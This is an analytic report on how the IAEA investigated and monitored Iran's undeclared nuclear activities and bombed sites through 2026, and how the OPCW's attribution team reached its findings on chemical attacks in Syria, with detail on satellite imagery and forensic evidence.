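In 2018 Israel announced that its agents had seized an archive of Iran's nuclear weapons work in Tehran. The IAEA now has the whole archive, according to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025). Later in 2018 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the United Nations about a secret nuclear warehouse at a rug-cleaning plant (Fortune, 2025). The plant was in Tehran's Turquzabad district, and The National reported that the archive mentioned the site.

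The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) describes how the agency followed up the allegation about Turquzabad with commercial satellite images before it asked for access to the site. The images showed items leaving between mid-July and mid-August 2018, before the agency received the allegation in September. From early November, they showed scraping and landscaping. The agency also asked Iran about containers that had come and gone since 2010.

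In January 2019 Iran told the agency that there was no undeclared material or activity at the site. In February inspectors took environmental samples there under the additional protocol, which Iran was then applying provisionally. The samples contained particles of processed natural uranium, probably from converting uranium from one chemical form to another.

Further analysis also found particles of slightly depleted uranium and of low-enriched uranium with traces of uranium-236. Uranium-236 forms in reactors and is extremely rare in nature, so its presence suggests that some of the uranium had once been reactor fuel. The agency had seen similar particles in Iran on imported centrifuge parts. The contamination at Turquzabad therefore seemed to have come from more than one place.

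To test Iran's explanations for the natural uranium, the agency sampled two declared Iranian plants. In November 2020 it called the explanations not technically credible. Iran had no explanation for the other particles until 2022, when it suggested, without giving evidence, that a third party had contaminated the site as sabotage.

The containers are still missing. The agency believes that Iran dismantled some at Turquzabad and moved others intact to an unknown place in 2018. In August 2023 Iran said that it had dismantled them all there and would provide details, but it had provided none by February 2025, according to the IAEA (2025). By then the agency had concluded that the containers had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both. The tip led to physical evidence within five months, but the images suggest that the most useful evidence was removed before the agency heard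 of the site.

### Varamin, Marivan and Lavisan-Shian

In July and August 2019 the agency sent Iran questions about three other sites. The IAEA (2020) said it put all its information about Iran through an "extensive and rigorous corroboration process". It reported that Iran did not answer the questions and, in January 2020, refused access to two of the sites, Varamin and Marivan. Iran let inspectors in later that year, after an agreement with Grossi, by then Director General. Samples from both sites contained man-made uranium particles.

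The agency believes that Iran ran a pilot plant at Varamin from 1999 to 2003 that milled uranium ore, converted it to oxide and made laboratory quantities of the fluorides needed for enrichment. Iran says the site produced sodium sulphate until 2004. The agency answered that neither its samples nor images from those years support this. Iran replied that failing to find sodium sulphate does not prove the site never made it. That is fair, but sodium sulphate production would not explain the uranium.

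The agency also thinks that containers from Varamin ended up at Turquzabad. Iran objects that this conclusion rests on a single poor satellite image, but the agency says its sample results also support the link. The enriched and depleted particles could not have come from Varamin, so the agency thinks they came from another unknown location.

Marivan, near the town of Abadeh, was an explosives test site. The agency had photographs of its bunkers and information that Iran had prepared to use neutron detectors there. Iran called the photographs fabricated, but they matched both commercial satellite images and what inspectors saw when they visited. Iran also said that a neighbouring area had been abandoned from 1994 to 2018, but images showed activity there. Demolition in that area began in July 2019, immediately after the agency had told Iran what it found at Turquzabad. Iran attributed the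 demolition to a private buyer who wanted scrap metal. The bunkers disappeared after the inspectors' visit, and Iran said that looters had stripped them before Iran pulled them down.

The case for Lavisan-Shian, a former military research site in Tehran, depends much more on documents. The agency assessed that in 2003 Iranians there drilled at least one disc of natural uranium metal into flakes and treated the flakes chemically. The disc was one of ten that together weighed about 10 kilograms. Iran cleared and levelled the site in 2003 and 2004. Iran says that inspectors took soil and plant samples in June 2004 and found no contamination. The agency looked for the disc at a declared laboratory and did not find it, but could not rule out that someone had melted it down.

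The agency told Iran in January 2022 that Lavisan-Shian was "no longer outstanding", and said the same of Marivan in 2023, after Iran gave a possible explanation for depleted uranium there. Neither statement meant that the agency accepted Iran's account of the site. It explained that further efforts on Lavisan-Shian were unlikely to produce results because Iran was providing so little information and had cleared the ground so thoroughly.

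### The assessment of May 2025

In November 2024 the Board asked Grossi for a comprehensive account of the past and present issues. He delivered the report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), on 31 May 2025. Grossi introduced it in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, saying the agency had concluded that the undeclared locations were part of a structured nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. Some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material, and the agency could not say whether that material was still outside safeguards. The agency also reported no credible indications that such a programme was still running, and Iran soon pointed this out.

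Albright and colleagues, who favoured sending Iran's case to the Security Council, give the fullest public summary. According to them, the agency concluded that Iran used the metal at Lavisan-Shian to make small neutron sources, which start the chain reaction in a bomb when explosives compress them. The Jerusalem Post dates two tests of these devices to 15 February and 3 July 2003. The agency also concluded that Iran carried out four explosive tests with full-scale hemispherical implosion systems at Marivan and planned another with nuclear material. It had no information on whether the planned test took place. For Varamin, it had a list of equipment and knew that Iran had packed the equipment into 13 containers, sorted by level of contamination.

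Another part of the assessment came from ordinary auditing. From 1995, Iran had carried out undeclared experiments in making uranium metal at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran. In 2011, inspectors measured 19.8 kilograms less leftover material than the 270.7 kilograms Iran had declared. According to Iran, the agency decided in 2014 that the amount involved was within measurement uncertainty.

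In 2022 Iran dissolved the material at another plant, where inspectors checked it again and found less uranium in the waste than Iran had declared in 2003 and 2004. In May 2024 the agency said measurement error could not explain the gap. Iran disputes the calculation. The agency thinks the metal discs at Lavisan-Shian came from these experiments. That could explain the gap, but the missing uranium could also have gone somewhere else.

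### Iran's reply

Iran answered on 3 June in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), arguing that the findings about the four locations came entirely from fabricated material supplied by Israel, which has sabotaged Iranian nuclear facilities, killed Iranian scientists and stayed outside the NPT. Iran's notes call the material forged rather than stolen, and a complaint about theft would have implied that the papers were real.

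Three years earlier, in a note archived as Iran Watch's *Explanatory Note* (2022), Iran had also argued that Israel could not use Iran's safeguards agreement to raise allegations, because a treaty gives no rights to states outside it. The argument is weak because Israel belongs to the IAEA, and the agency's Statute invites every member to supply information it thinks would help the agency.

Iran's complaint about disclosure is stronger. In 2022 it said that the agency's supporting documents on Marivan were two images of an unknown place, which anyone could have produced. In 2025 it said it had seen no supporting documents for the claims about the uranium disc and the neutron sources. The agency says it gave Iran detailed information, including photographs. Under the additional protocol, the agency must state its reasons when it asks for access, as Iran stressed in a 2020 note circulated by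 the IAEA. But neither the protocol nor the safeguards agreement entitles a state to examine the original documents. Without them, Iran's experts cannot test the paper or check a file's history, and a government that was the victim of a forgery would struggle to prove it. Russia's proposed disclosure rule was meant to address this problem.

Iran also said that the Board had closed all these matters in 2015. The Board did close its consideration of the evidence it had at the time, but inspectors found the uranium particles at Turquzabad more than three years later.

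Iran argues that a few particles do not show that any quantity of nuclear material was ever present, and that sabotage is the most likely explanation. It said its security services had recently found clues pointing to saboteurs, and offered to provide more. Sabotage is conceivable, since Israel has a motive and has carried out operations inside Iran. But the saboteurs would have had to contaminate three sites with several kinds of uranium. A diplomatic source quoted in Dawn's *IAEA accuses Iran of enriching uranium over 'deal limit'* (2022) found this "not easy to believe" because of how the material was distributed. Sabotage would also not explain why the laboratory's accounts do not balance, or why Turquzabad was scraped before inspectors arrived. Iran attributes the scraping to a tenant tidying up for the landlord.

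Iran's objection to some of the imagery is stronger. The agency noted that trucks seen at Marivan and Turquzabad in the summer of 2018 had similar features. Iran replied that it is a large country with many similar trucks.

### What the samples confirmed

Inspectors established for themselves that processed uranium had been present at three undeclared places, and that Turquzabad had particles of several types. Satellite images showed demolition, landscaping and containers being moved. These findings also support the documents, because intelligence had pointed to particular places, and samples from all three that inspectors could usefully test contained uranium. Invented documents would not have led to that result unless someone had also planted the particles.

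The documents pointed to real places, but that does not prove that every page is authentic. The particles cannot show that anyone drilled a disc at Lavisan-Shian, made neutron sources from it or set off four implosion systems at Marivan. The matching bunkers make it likely that the photographs show the real site, but they do not establish what the equipment was for. The evidence for these claims, and for the organisation that supposedly connected the sites, still comes mainly from documents and the people who supplied them. The claims are consistent with each other and with the physical evidence, so they are probably true in outline, but there is no sample that would persuade a reader who distrusts the source.

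### The Board's resolution of 12 June 2025

The United States, Britain, France and Germany drafted a resolution finding Iran in noncompliance. Nineteen of the Board's 35 members voted for it, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 states abstained and two did not vote, DW reported.

The text, which the IAEA (2025) published, makes three findings on separate legal grounds:

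- Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities was noncompliance under Article XII.C of the agency's Statute.
- The agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted, which is the test in Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement.
- Grossi's inability to give assurance that the programme was peaceful raised questions for the Security Council under Article III.B.4 of the Statute.

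The Board therefore found Iran in breach for its conduct over the previous six years. It mentioned the weapons work of 2003 only in the preamble, as a conclusion that it noted with concern, so the finding depended less on foreign documents than the 2011 finding against Syria did. Iran had to account for uranium that the agency's own inspectors had found, whether or not the archive was genuine.

The Board left the timing of its report to the Security Council for later. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day.

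## Monitoring Iran by satellite since June 2025

The IAEA stopped its inspections in Iran when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. By the end of the month it had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, and none has entered a bombed nuclear site since. The agency has monitored those sites through commercial satellite images and open sources, according to its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

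### How access came and went

The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June 2025, and the attacks ended two days later. In July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Inspectors returned to the undamaged Bushehr power plant in late August. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for all declared sites. According to the IAEA, inspectors would give notice before visiting undamaged sites, and Iran would report on the bombed sites and their nuclear material as soon as possible.

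Iran never sent that report, but it let inspectors into more of the undamaged sites. On 20 November the Board asked Grossi for details of Iran's uranium stockpile, including quantities and locations. The same day, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. Some visits continued, and by 27 February 2026 the IAEA had been to every undamaged facility except an unfinished power plant with no nuclear material.

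The United States and Israel attacked again the next day, and the agency stopped work for a second time. In June 2026 its inspectors returned to Bushehr, and Washington and Tehran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war. At the time, Grossi expected wider inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). By mid-November inspectors had visited Bushehr again but still had no access to the bombed sites.

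### The uranium left unverified

The agency estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium when the attacks began. Most of it was low-enriched, but 440.9 kilograms was enriched to as much as 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this material. The agency estimated the other eight kilograms from information Iran provided and the plants' past operation.

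The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. The 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the basis for the common estimate of ten weapons. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* notes that Iran would first have to enrich the material further.

The agency aims to detect any diversion of uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more within one month, so at the end of July 2025 it told Iran that verification was already overdue. By December 2026 nearly 18 months had passed.

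The IAEA normally uses seals, cameras and visits to keep an unbroken record of where nuclear material is, which it calls continuity of knowledge. It has lost that record for the bombed sites, and satellites cannot replace it. Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent weighs only about 650 kilograms as uranium hexafluoride, so a few trucks could move all of it, even in heavy containers.

The IAEA could rebuild much of its record of Iran's uranium if Iran reported what it still has and let inspectors measure it. But if the total fell short of the June 2025 figure, inspectors might struggle to tell whether bombs had scattered the missing uranium or Iran had hidden it. The record of centrifuges is in worse shape. Since February 2021, inspectors have had no access to the workshops that make them, and the agency says it will never be able to restore its knowledge of how many Iran produced.

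After warning Iran in January 2026, the agency gave no conclusion in its annual safeguards report for 2025 on the material it could not verify. The IAEA Board noted the lack of a conclusion in a resolution of 10 June 2026.

### Damage and rebuilding

The agency had much more to say about buildings. It assessed the damage from the June 2025 attacks site by site, using commercial images:

| Site | The agency's assessment |
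|---|---|
| Natanz, main enrichment plant | Extensive damage, with signs of direct hits on the underground halls |
| Natanz, pilot plant | Part above ground destroyed, underground part extensively damaged |
| Fordow enrichment plant | Very significant damage expected |
| Isfahan | Damage to the uranium conversion plant, three fuel-related plants and a centrifuge workshop |
| Karaj | Two centrifuge-component buildings destroyed |
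| Khondab | Reactor hit, heavy water plant damaged and no longer operating |
| Tehran research reactor | No sign of an attack |

The agency wrote only that it "expected" serious damage at Fordow, which lies deep inside a mountain. This was an inference about the underground halls, which nobody could photograph.

During the 2026 war the agency could also compare images with Iran's reports. Iran said on 27 March that the heavy water plant at Khondab had been attacked, and two days later the agency saw severe damage there. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that the agency found a damaged structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr. The agency saw damage to the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz. The Jerusalem Post reported that David Albright's Institute for Science and International Security found little new damage to the enrichment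 plants.

Repairs are harder to interpret than damage. In October 2025 Grossi said he saw no sign of "any substantive work" at the bombed sites, according to Iran International's *No signs of suspicious work at bombed Iranian sites, IAEA chief says* (2025). By February 2026 the agency was reporting activity at some of them, including Natanz and Fordow, but said it could not confirm the activity's "nature and purpose" without access.

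Independent analysts Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2026) reported in *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Complex* that Iran had put a new roof on a bombed building at Isfahan. They think the building was for making centrifuges, partly because it has an annex like the one at a known workshop near Karaj. The Israeli military had also said that centrifuges were made in that area. The IAEA agrees that the attacks hit a centrifuge workshop at Isfahan, but its report does not identify the building. A similar annex is weak evidence, and the Israeli statement comes from the government that bombed the site. Iran may have built the roof to hide salvage work or simply to keep out rain.

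Analysts have also watched a tunnel complex near Natanz known as Pickaxe Mountain, which is not on the agency's list of Iran's 22 declared facilities. In *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that between June and September 2025 Iran finished a fence around the site, strengthened tunnel entrances and dug faster. This does not contradict Grossi's October 2025 statement, which was about the sites the United States had bombed.

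L'Orient Today's *Satellite images show Iran repairing and fortifying sites amid US tensions* describes the construction of a new building at Parchin, a military site. Images showed a bare frame in October 2025 and a roof in November. By mid-February 2026, the building was hidden under what experts think is concrete.

### The traffic at the Isfahan tunnels

The tunnel complex at Isfahan has three known entrances. In its report of 27 February 2026, the IAEA confirmed for the first time that Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent there. It presumably knew this from Iran's declarations and its own inspections.

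An image taken on 9 June 2025, four days before the war, shows a flatbed truck at the complex with 18 large sealed containers. It attracted wide attention only in March 2026, when Le Monde published an analysis. In *Iran likely transferred highly enriched uranium to Isfahan before the June strikes*, Diaz-Maurin thought the load was probably highly enriched uranium. According to a summary of Balluffier's *Satellite Image Shows Mysterious Cargo at Iranian Nuclear Site in 2025* (2026), other experts suggested different nuclear materials or a deliberate deception. The agency's later confirmation makes Diaz-Maurin's reading more plausible. It also makes the delivery less suspicious, because Iran was already using the tunnels to store such material for declared plants.

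After the attacks, earth and rubble blocked all three entrances. According to Iran International, Albright's institute estimated in July 2025 that Iran would have to clear about 20 metres of debris to reach the uranium, and saw no digging equipment. As long as the debris lay undisturbed, analysts had good reason to think that whatever was inside had stayed there, unless the complex had an exit they did not know about.

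By January 2026 the northernmost entrance was open, with vehicles nearby, and that reassurance had gone. Satellites can easily miss a single trip. Suppose a truck stands at the entrance for two hours, and satellites photograph the site three times in 24 hours at random moments. The chance of catching the truck is:

1 − (22/24)³ ≈ 23%

If trucks make ten such visits on different days, the chance of seeing at least one rises to about 93 per cent. Analysts are therefore likely to notice regular traffic but may well miss a single removal, especially at night.

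On 6 February 2026, the IAEA wrote to Iran that commercial images showed "regular vehicular activity" around the tunnel entrance. It therefore asked to check the design of the relevant parts of the complex and verify the uranium in them as soon as possible.

The agency already had a right to inspect these parts of the tunnels because they belonged to four declared facilities. This made the legal position much simpler than in North Korea in 1993, when the agency needed a special inspection to enter undeclared sites. The image gave it a reason to press for a prompt visit, even without proof that the trucks were involved in any wrongdoing.

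Iran replied the same day that attacks on the complex had been illegal and that normal safeguards were "untenable" for legal, technical and operational reasons, but said it remained willing to engage. Three days earlier, Grossi had rejected a similar argument, writing that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of threats.

Albright and colleagues had published a likely explanation for at least some of the traffic a week before the agency's letter. Their images of 24 and 29 January show dump trucks carrying soil towards the tunnels and Iran burying the middle and southern entrances. They thought Iran was preparing to be attacked again, because it had done the same before the American strikes of June 2025. They could not tell what the vehicles at the northern entrance were doing, but thought Iran was more likely to be moving equipment in than out.

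The traffic had stopped by 8 February, according to Balkanweb's report of the institute's next analysis. This is compatible with the agency's letter, sent two days earlier. But in its report at the end of the month, the agency repeated the observation without saying that soil trucks might explain it, or whether the traffic had continued. The institute published its pictures with its interpretation, so other analysts could check them, while the agency's report contains no images. The agency has reason to be cautious, since a wrong guess about a truck would damage its case with the Board. But someone who read only its report could easily imagine uranium leaving the tunnels, while the public images point more towards Iran shutting them.

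Iran has since added roadblocks at all three entrances. Barry's *New Satellite Images Show Iran Expanding Defenses Around Esfahan Nuclear Tunnel Complex* reported that analysts saw them in an 8 April image from the European company Airbus. Planet announced its restrictions on images of Iran the same month.

### An enrichment plant without a known location

On 12 June 2025, the day of the Board's noncompliance finding, Iran told the agency in a letter that it "intends to establish" a fourth enrichment plant, the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant. Iran gave its location as the site of the Nuclear Reactors Fuel Company and said that the agency could examine the design documents at the plant. Inspectors planned to go on 13 June, but the war began that morning, so they saw neither the plant nor the documents.

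In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the exact location of an Iranian enrichment plant or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in the Isfahan tunnels, but a senior diplomat said its location was unknown. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* also places it in the tunnels, and CSIS considers a tunnel just north of Isfahan the likely site.

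These three assessments agree, but they are probably not independent evidence. It was widely known that Iran was planning a plant at Isfahan and that a large tunnel complex was nearby, and a tunnel is the obvious place for a plant that Iran expects others to bomb. No public image shows centrifuges going in. Iran said in February 2026 that both the plant and the tunnel complex had been attacked, which is consistent with the plant being in the tunnels but does not confirm it.

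Imagery analysts have almost no information about this plant. The agency has never had a plan of it to compare with new pictures, and an underground centrifuge hall needs no large building on the surface. There may also have been no working plant to find, since Iran's letter described an intention and the hall may have been empty at the time of the bombing.

The missing design documents matter more than the missing images. Under a rule that Iran accepted in 2003, a state must send the agency design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. Iran stopped applying the rule in February 2021, and the agency says Iran had no right to do so on its own. If Iran had followed the rule, the agency would probably have known the plant's location before the war. On 18 February 2026 the agency offered to examine the documents in Tehran instead of at the bombed plant, which would have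 spared Iran an inspection there. By November Iran had still not let the agency see them.

### The position in November and December 2026

In its report of 13 November, the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan plant and suggested "technical and gradual measures" for bringing inspectors back. Iran had told the agency that talks on inspections could not proceed while the US president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran also said it would resume full safeguards once conditions allowed.

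At the Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

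The attacks stopped the inspections of June 2025 and February 2026, as Najafi says, but they do not explain why Iran has never reported on the bombed sites, which it could have done by letter. Iran has a real security problem, because a verified account of where the uranium is could help an attacker choose targets. But the agency had offered to take Iran's security concerns into account, and in Cairo Iran had accepted procedures for all its declared sites.

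On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, set a further condition, saying that the agency could not demand inspections of attacked sites while it was unwilling to condemn the attacks (quoted in Rahman 2026, *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*). Grossi had told the Board in June that an attack on any nuclear facility was "unacceptable, a no-go, taboo" (IAEA 2026), but Eslami wanted him to condemn the American and Israeli attacks specifically.

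## The OPCW's attribution team and its Syria reports

Until 2018, the OPCW had no power to name those who used chemical weapons in Syria. Its Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) has since named perpetrators in five reports. For most of that time Syria refused to let the team in, so the investigators had to work from outside the country.

### Why the OPCW began to name perpetrators

From 2015, a separate body, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, identified perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The UN Security Council created it, and the UN and the OPCW ran it together. It blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including a sarin attack on the town of Khan Sheikhoun in April 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, rejected the findings and vetoed the mechanism's renewal, and its mandate ended in November 2017.

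No state has a veto at the OPCW. On 27 June 2018, a special session of the member states adopted a British proposal by 82 votes to 24. The decision required the secretariat to identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria that the Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) had found certain or likely to have happened, and that the joint mechanism had not reported on.

Russia argued that the decision exceeded the Chemical Weapons Convention. It said that only the Security Council could assign blame, and that the OPCW could do so only if states amended the treaty. In the team's first report, the OPCW (2020) set out the legal basis for the team's work. The convention lets the Conference of the States Parties decide on any matter related to the treaty, and obliges the secretariat to carry out the tasks the Conference delegates. Under an annex, investigators of alleged attacks must also report anything that might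 help identify the origin of the weapons.

The annex only partly supports the OPCW, since a weapon may not have originated with whoever used it. The Conference's general power is a stronger argument. Russia's point about the Security Council also loses some force because the team only reports facts, and governments still decide on compliance and penalties.

### What the team may find, and what it has found

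The team can name people, military units, armed groups and governments that were directly or indirectly involved in an attack, though the names of Syrian officers are blacked out in its latest public report. Its standard of proof is "reasonable grounds", meaning a sufficient and reliable body of information. This is lower than the standard of a criminal court. The team cannot convict anyone, but it passes its files to a UN body that prepares cases for courts.

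Syria and Russia often said that opposition groups had staged attacks to incriminate the government. The team interpreted its mandate to treat staging an attack with real chemical weapons as using them, so it could have named any opposition group that did this.

| Report | Place and date of attack | Agent | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin | Syrian air force planes dropped bombs, affecting at least 16 and 60 people |
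| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 25 March 2017 | Chlorine | A Syrian air force helicopter dropped a cylinder through a hospital roof, affecting at least 30 people |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | A Syrian air force helicopter under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite army unit, dropped a cylinder |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | A Tiger Forces helicopter dropped two cylinders, killing 43 people |
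| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulphur mustard | The Islamic State group fired artillery shells |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | A Syrian air force helicopter under the control of the Tiger Forces dropped a cylinder |

The Douma report became the most disputed of the five. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* summarizes it. The Marea report is some evidence that the team did not exist only to blame the Syrian government, although Syria and Russia had no reason to object to that report.

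### Ltamenah and Bellingcat's earlier identification of the bomb

In April 2020 the team identified the sarin bombs at Ltamenah as M4000s, a Syrian design. Bellingcat, an investigative group that works mainly from public sources, had published the same identification in November 2017. Bellingcat's *The Open Source Hunt for Syria's Favourite Sarin Bomb* explains how the group identified the bomb.

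Bellingcat began with a video from Ltamenah showing a metal filling cap that looked like one from Khan Sheikhoun. The FFM published photographs and measurements of the Ltamenah debris in early November 2017, and these showed that the two caps had the same design and dimensions. Days earlier, Russian officials defending Syria had shown reporters a diagram of the M4000 with its measurements. The tail debris from Ltamenah had the same fin arrangement as the diagram, and its width was close to the 460 millimetres shown.

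In 2019 a reader sent Bellingcat a video from April 2013 that appeared to show a complete M4000. Bellingcat and the research group Forensic Architecture each made a three-dimensional model of the bomb from the video. They knew the filling cap was 107 millimetres wide, and the bomb was about 4.3 times as wide, which again gave a width of 460 millimetres.

Bellingcat did not reach its conclusions independently of the OPCW, since it relied on the OPCW's measurements of the debris. But Bellingcat showed its comparisons, so readers could check them. The diagram came from a government that was trying to clear Syria, so it is unlikely that anyone had altered it to fit the debris.

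Sceptics could also use the old videos to argue that rebels could have collected M4000 parts years earlier and planted them. Bellingcat could not rule this out from pictures, but the OPCW's team had the actual fragments. It opened two filling caps and part of the mechanism that mixes the chemicals inside the bomb, and had samples from inside them analysed. All three parts were so hard to open that the team thought it extremely unlikely that anyone had added sarin later. The team named the aircraft, the air force brigade and the airbase as well as the type of bomb.

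### Four explanations for the Kafr Zeita attack

The OPCW's report on Kafr Zeita shows the team's method in the most detail. On the evening of 1 October 2016, people in a valley near this opposition-held town heard a helicopter and then an impact, without the loud explosion of an ordinary bomb. Some noticed a smell like chlorine-based cleaning products. The team identified 62 people with symptoms. At least 35 of them received hospital treatment, and nobody died.

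The next morning a yellow gas cylinder lay near the entrance to a cave system that fighters were using. The FFM concluded in January 2022 that someone had used it as a chemical weapon. From March 2024 to December 2025 the attribution team reviewed over 15,600 files, which it kept on a network with no outside connection, and 53 witness statements. It considered four explanations:

- someone had released a chemical in the valley and planted a cylinder from an earlier attack;
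- nobody had released anything, and people had planted an empty commercial cylinder and pretended to be ill;
- an aircraft had dropped the cylinder;
- someone had fired or released it from the ground.

The former Syrian government had also argued that a chlorine attack on an open valley would have been militarily pointless. The team noted that the wind was very light that evening. Chlorine is about two and a half times as heavy as air, so in light wind it stays close to where it escapes and sinks to low ground.

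### What the cylinder showed

The OPCW had held the cylinder since April 2017, so the team could test it without entering Syria. The team took 12 samples: six of rust, four of paint and two of brass from the broken valve. The rust on the neck contained about seven times as much chloride as the rust on the body, as expected if chlorine had escaped from the top.

The team also commissioned research into how chlorine reacts with this type of paint. Laboratories found the resulting compound on the cylinder, and it was 21 times as concentrated near the neck as further down. Bleach can produce the compound too, so the paint alone could not show that the source was chlorine gas.

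Chlorine gas removes zinc from the surface of brass and leaves a red-brown layer of copper. A forensic laboratory exposed brass similar to that of the broken valve to chlorine gas for 30 minutes and got that colour, whereas bleach turned the metal black-green. A photograph taken about 15 hours after the attack shows red-brown metal on the valve.

The colour also helped the team date the exposure. On a similar cylinder from Saraqib, the brass had visibly corroded within 14 days, so the team ruled out that this cylinder was left over from an earlier attack. The comparison relies on one other valve and can only place the exposure within the previous couple of weeks. It is persuasive mainly because the team knew of no other alleged attack with a chlorine cylinder nearby in that period.

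Anyone who planted an empty commercial cylinder would have had to reproduce both the chemical traces and the damage. A ballistics expert simulated impacts on rocky ground and found that the bulging at the head matched a nose-first impact at about 120 metres per second. A cylinder dropped from the top of the valley, which is 20 to 30 metres deep, would reach at most about 24 metres per second. The FFM had found no traces of explosives on the cylinder.

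The team also argued that anyone trying to frame Syrian forces in 2016 would more likely have copied a weapon those forces were already known to use. The cylinder had been strapped into a metal cradle with three fins, and this was the first known attack with a munition of that kind. Syrian forces later used the design repeatedly.

### From the impact to an aircraft

A second expert ran more than 40,000 simulations to find which combinations of speed and height would produce the impact. Without air resistance, a falling object's speed on impact follows from

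*v*² = *u*² + 2*gh*

where *u* is the aircraft's speed, *h* its height above the ground and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. With *v* at 120 metres per second, this simple formula gives heights a little below the simulated ones, as it should, because air slows the cylinder:

| Aircraft | Speed | Height from the formula | Simulated height | Angle of descent below horizontal |
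|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow helicopter | 10 m/s | 730 m | 800 m | 85° |
| Fast helicopter | 70 m/s | 480 m | 550 m | 57° |
| Slow aeroplane | 110 m/s | 120 m | 150 m | 25° |

The cylinder had also struck within 20 degrees of perpendicular to the ground. The team used satellite measurements from September 2016 to model the terrain, which sloped by up to 45 degrees near the point of impact. A slow helicopter could have dropped the cylinder at that angle if the ground was fairly level in its direction of flight. A fast helicopter could have done so only if it was flying towards rising ground, and an aeroplane only if it was flying almost straight at the steepest part of the slope.

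The report describes that slope inconsistently. In one paragraph the ground slopes down ahead of an aircraft flying from north-west to south-east, and in another it rises. This matters because the team ruled out an aeroplane partly because no witness described a flight in that direction.

The conclusion rests on more than the direction. Twenty witnesses said they saw or heard a helicopter. The improvised cradle was probably too weak to hold the cylinder under a wing, and few pilots would fly so low and slowly over a battlefield to drop one cylinder. The simulations show that a helicopter could have caused the damage, but the main reasons to think that one did are the witnesses' accounts and the design of the munition.

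### Tracing the helicopter to Hama

The team concluded that the helicopter was an Mi-8/17, one of the few types in Syria that could carry the weapon and let a crew push it out. Thirteen airbases were within range. The team excluded six held by opposition forces, which had no crewed aircraft, and Aleppo, which was too close to the fighting. It then commissioned satellite images from August to October 2016 of the remaining six, and specialists found Mi-8/17s at four of them.

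The images could not show which of the four bases the helicopter had left, so the team relied on witnesses, including at least five spotters who watched for aircraft and warned residents. They pointed to Hama, 34 kilometres away. Images of Hama showed four working Mi-8/17s on 13 September and five on 5 October. An image from the day after the attack showed two helicopters but was not sharp enough to identify their type.

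The flight records for Hama do not list a suitable flight. Experts told the team that Syria might well have left a chemical mission out of its records. That is plausible, but the team could then explain the records whether or not they listed the flight, so the records do not support its conclusion.

The Russian air force also flew Mi-8/17s in Syria and was striking the same area. The team found no information that Russia had flown this helicopter. It cited documents and witness evidence that the Syrian air force had assigned helicopters at Hama to the Tiger Forces. This evidence is weaker than the chemical evidence because it links the Tiger Forces to the base's helicopters in general rather than to this flight. The team could not establish who gave the order.

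### What the images proved and what they supported

The team's case would have been much weaker without photographs from the morning after the attack. The cylinder did not reach the OPCW for more than six months, and during that time there was no official chain of custody, the record of who held a piece of evidence at each moment. A munitions specialist compared the cylinder with the photographs and concluded that they showed the same one. Photographs also showed the colour of the valve before it corroded, as well as fragments of the cradle. Using software that calculates an object's shape from photographs, the team fitted those fragments into a model of the whole munition.

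The team authenticated images partly by checking their metadata, the information a camera stores with a picture, such as the time. It also used geolocation, matching the landscape in a picture to maps and satellite images. It did not describe these checks for each picture, so outsiders cannot repeat them. It did report that it could not verify recordings said to contain the pilot's radio messages, or a video of Syrian commanders meeting near the front that day.

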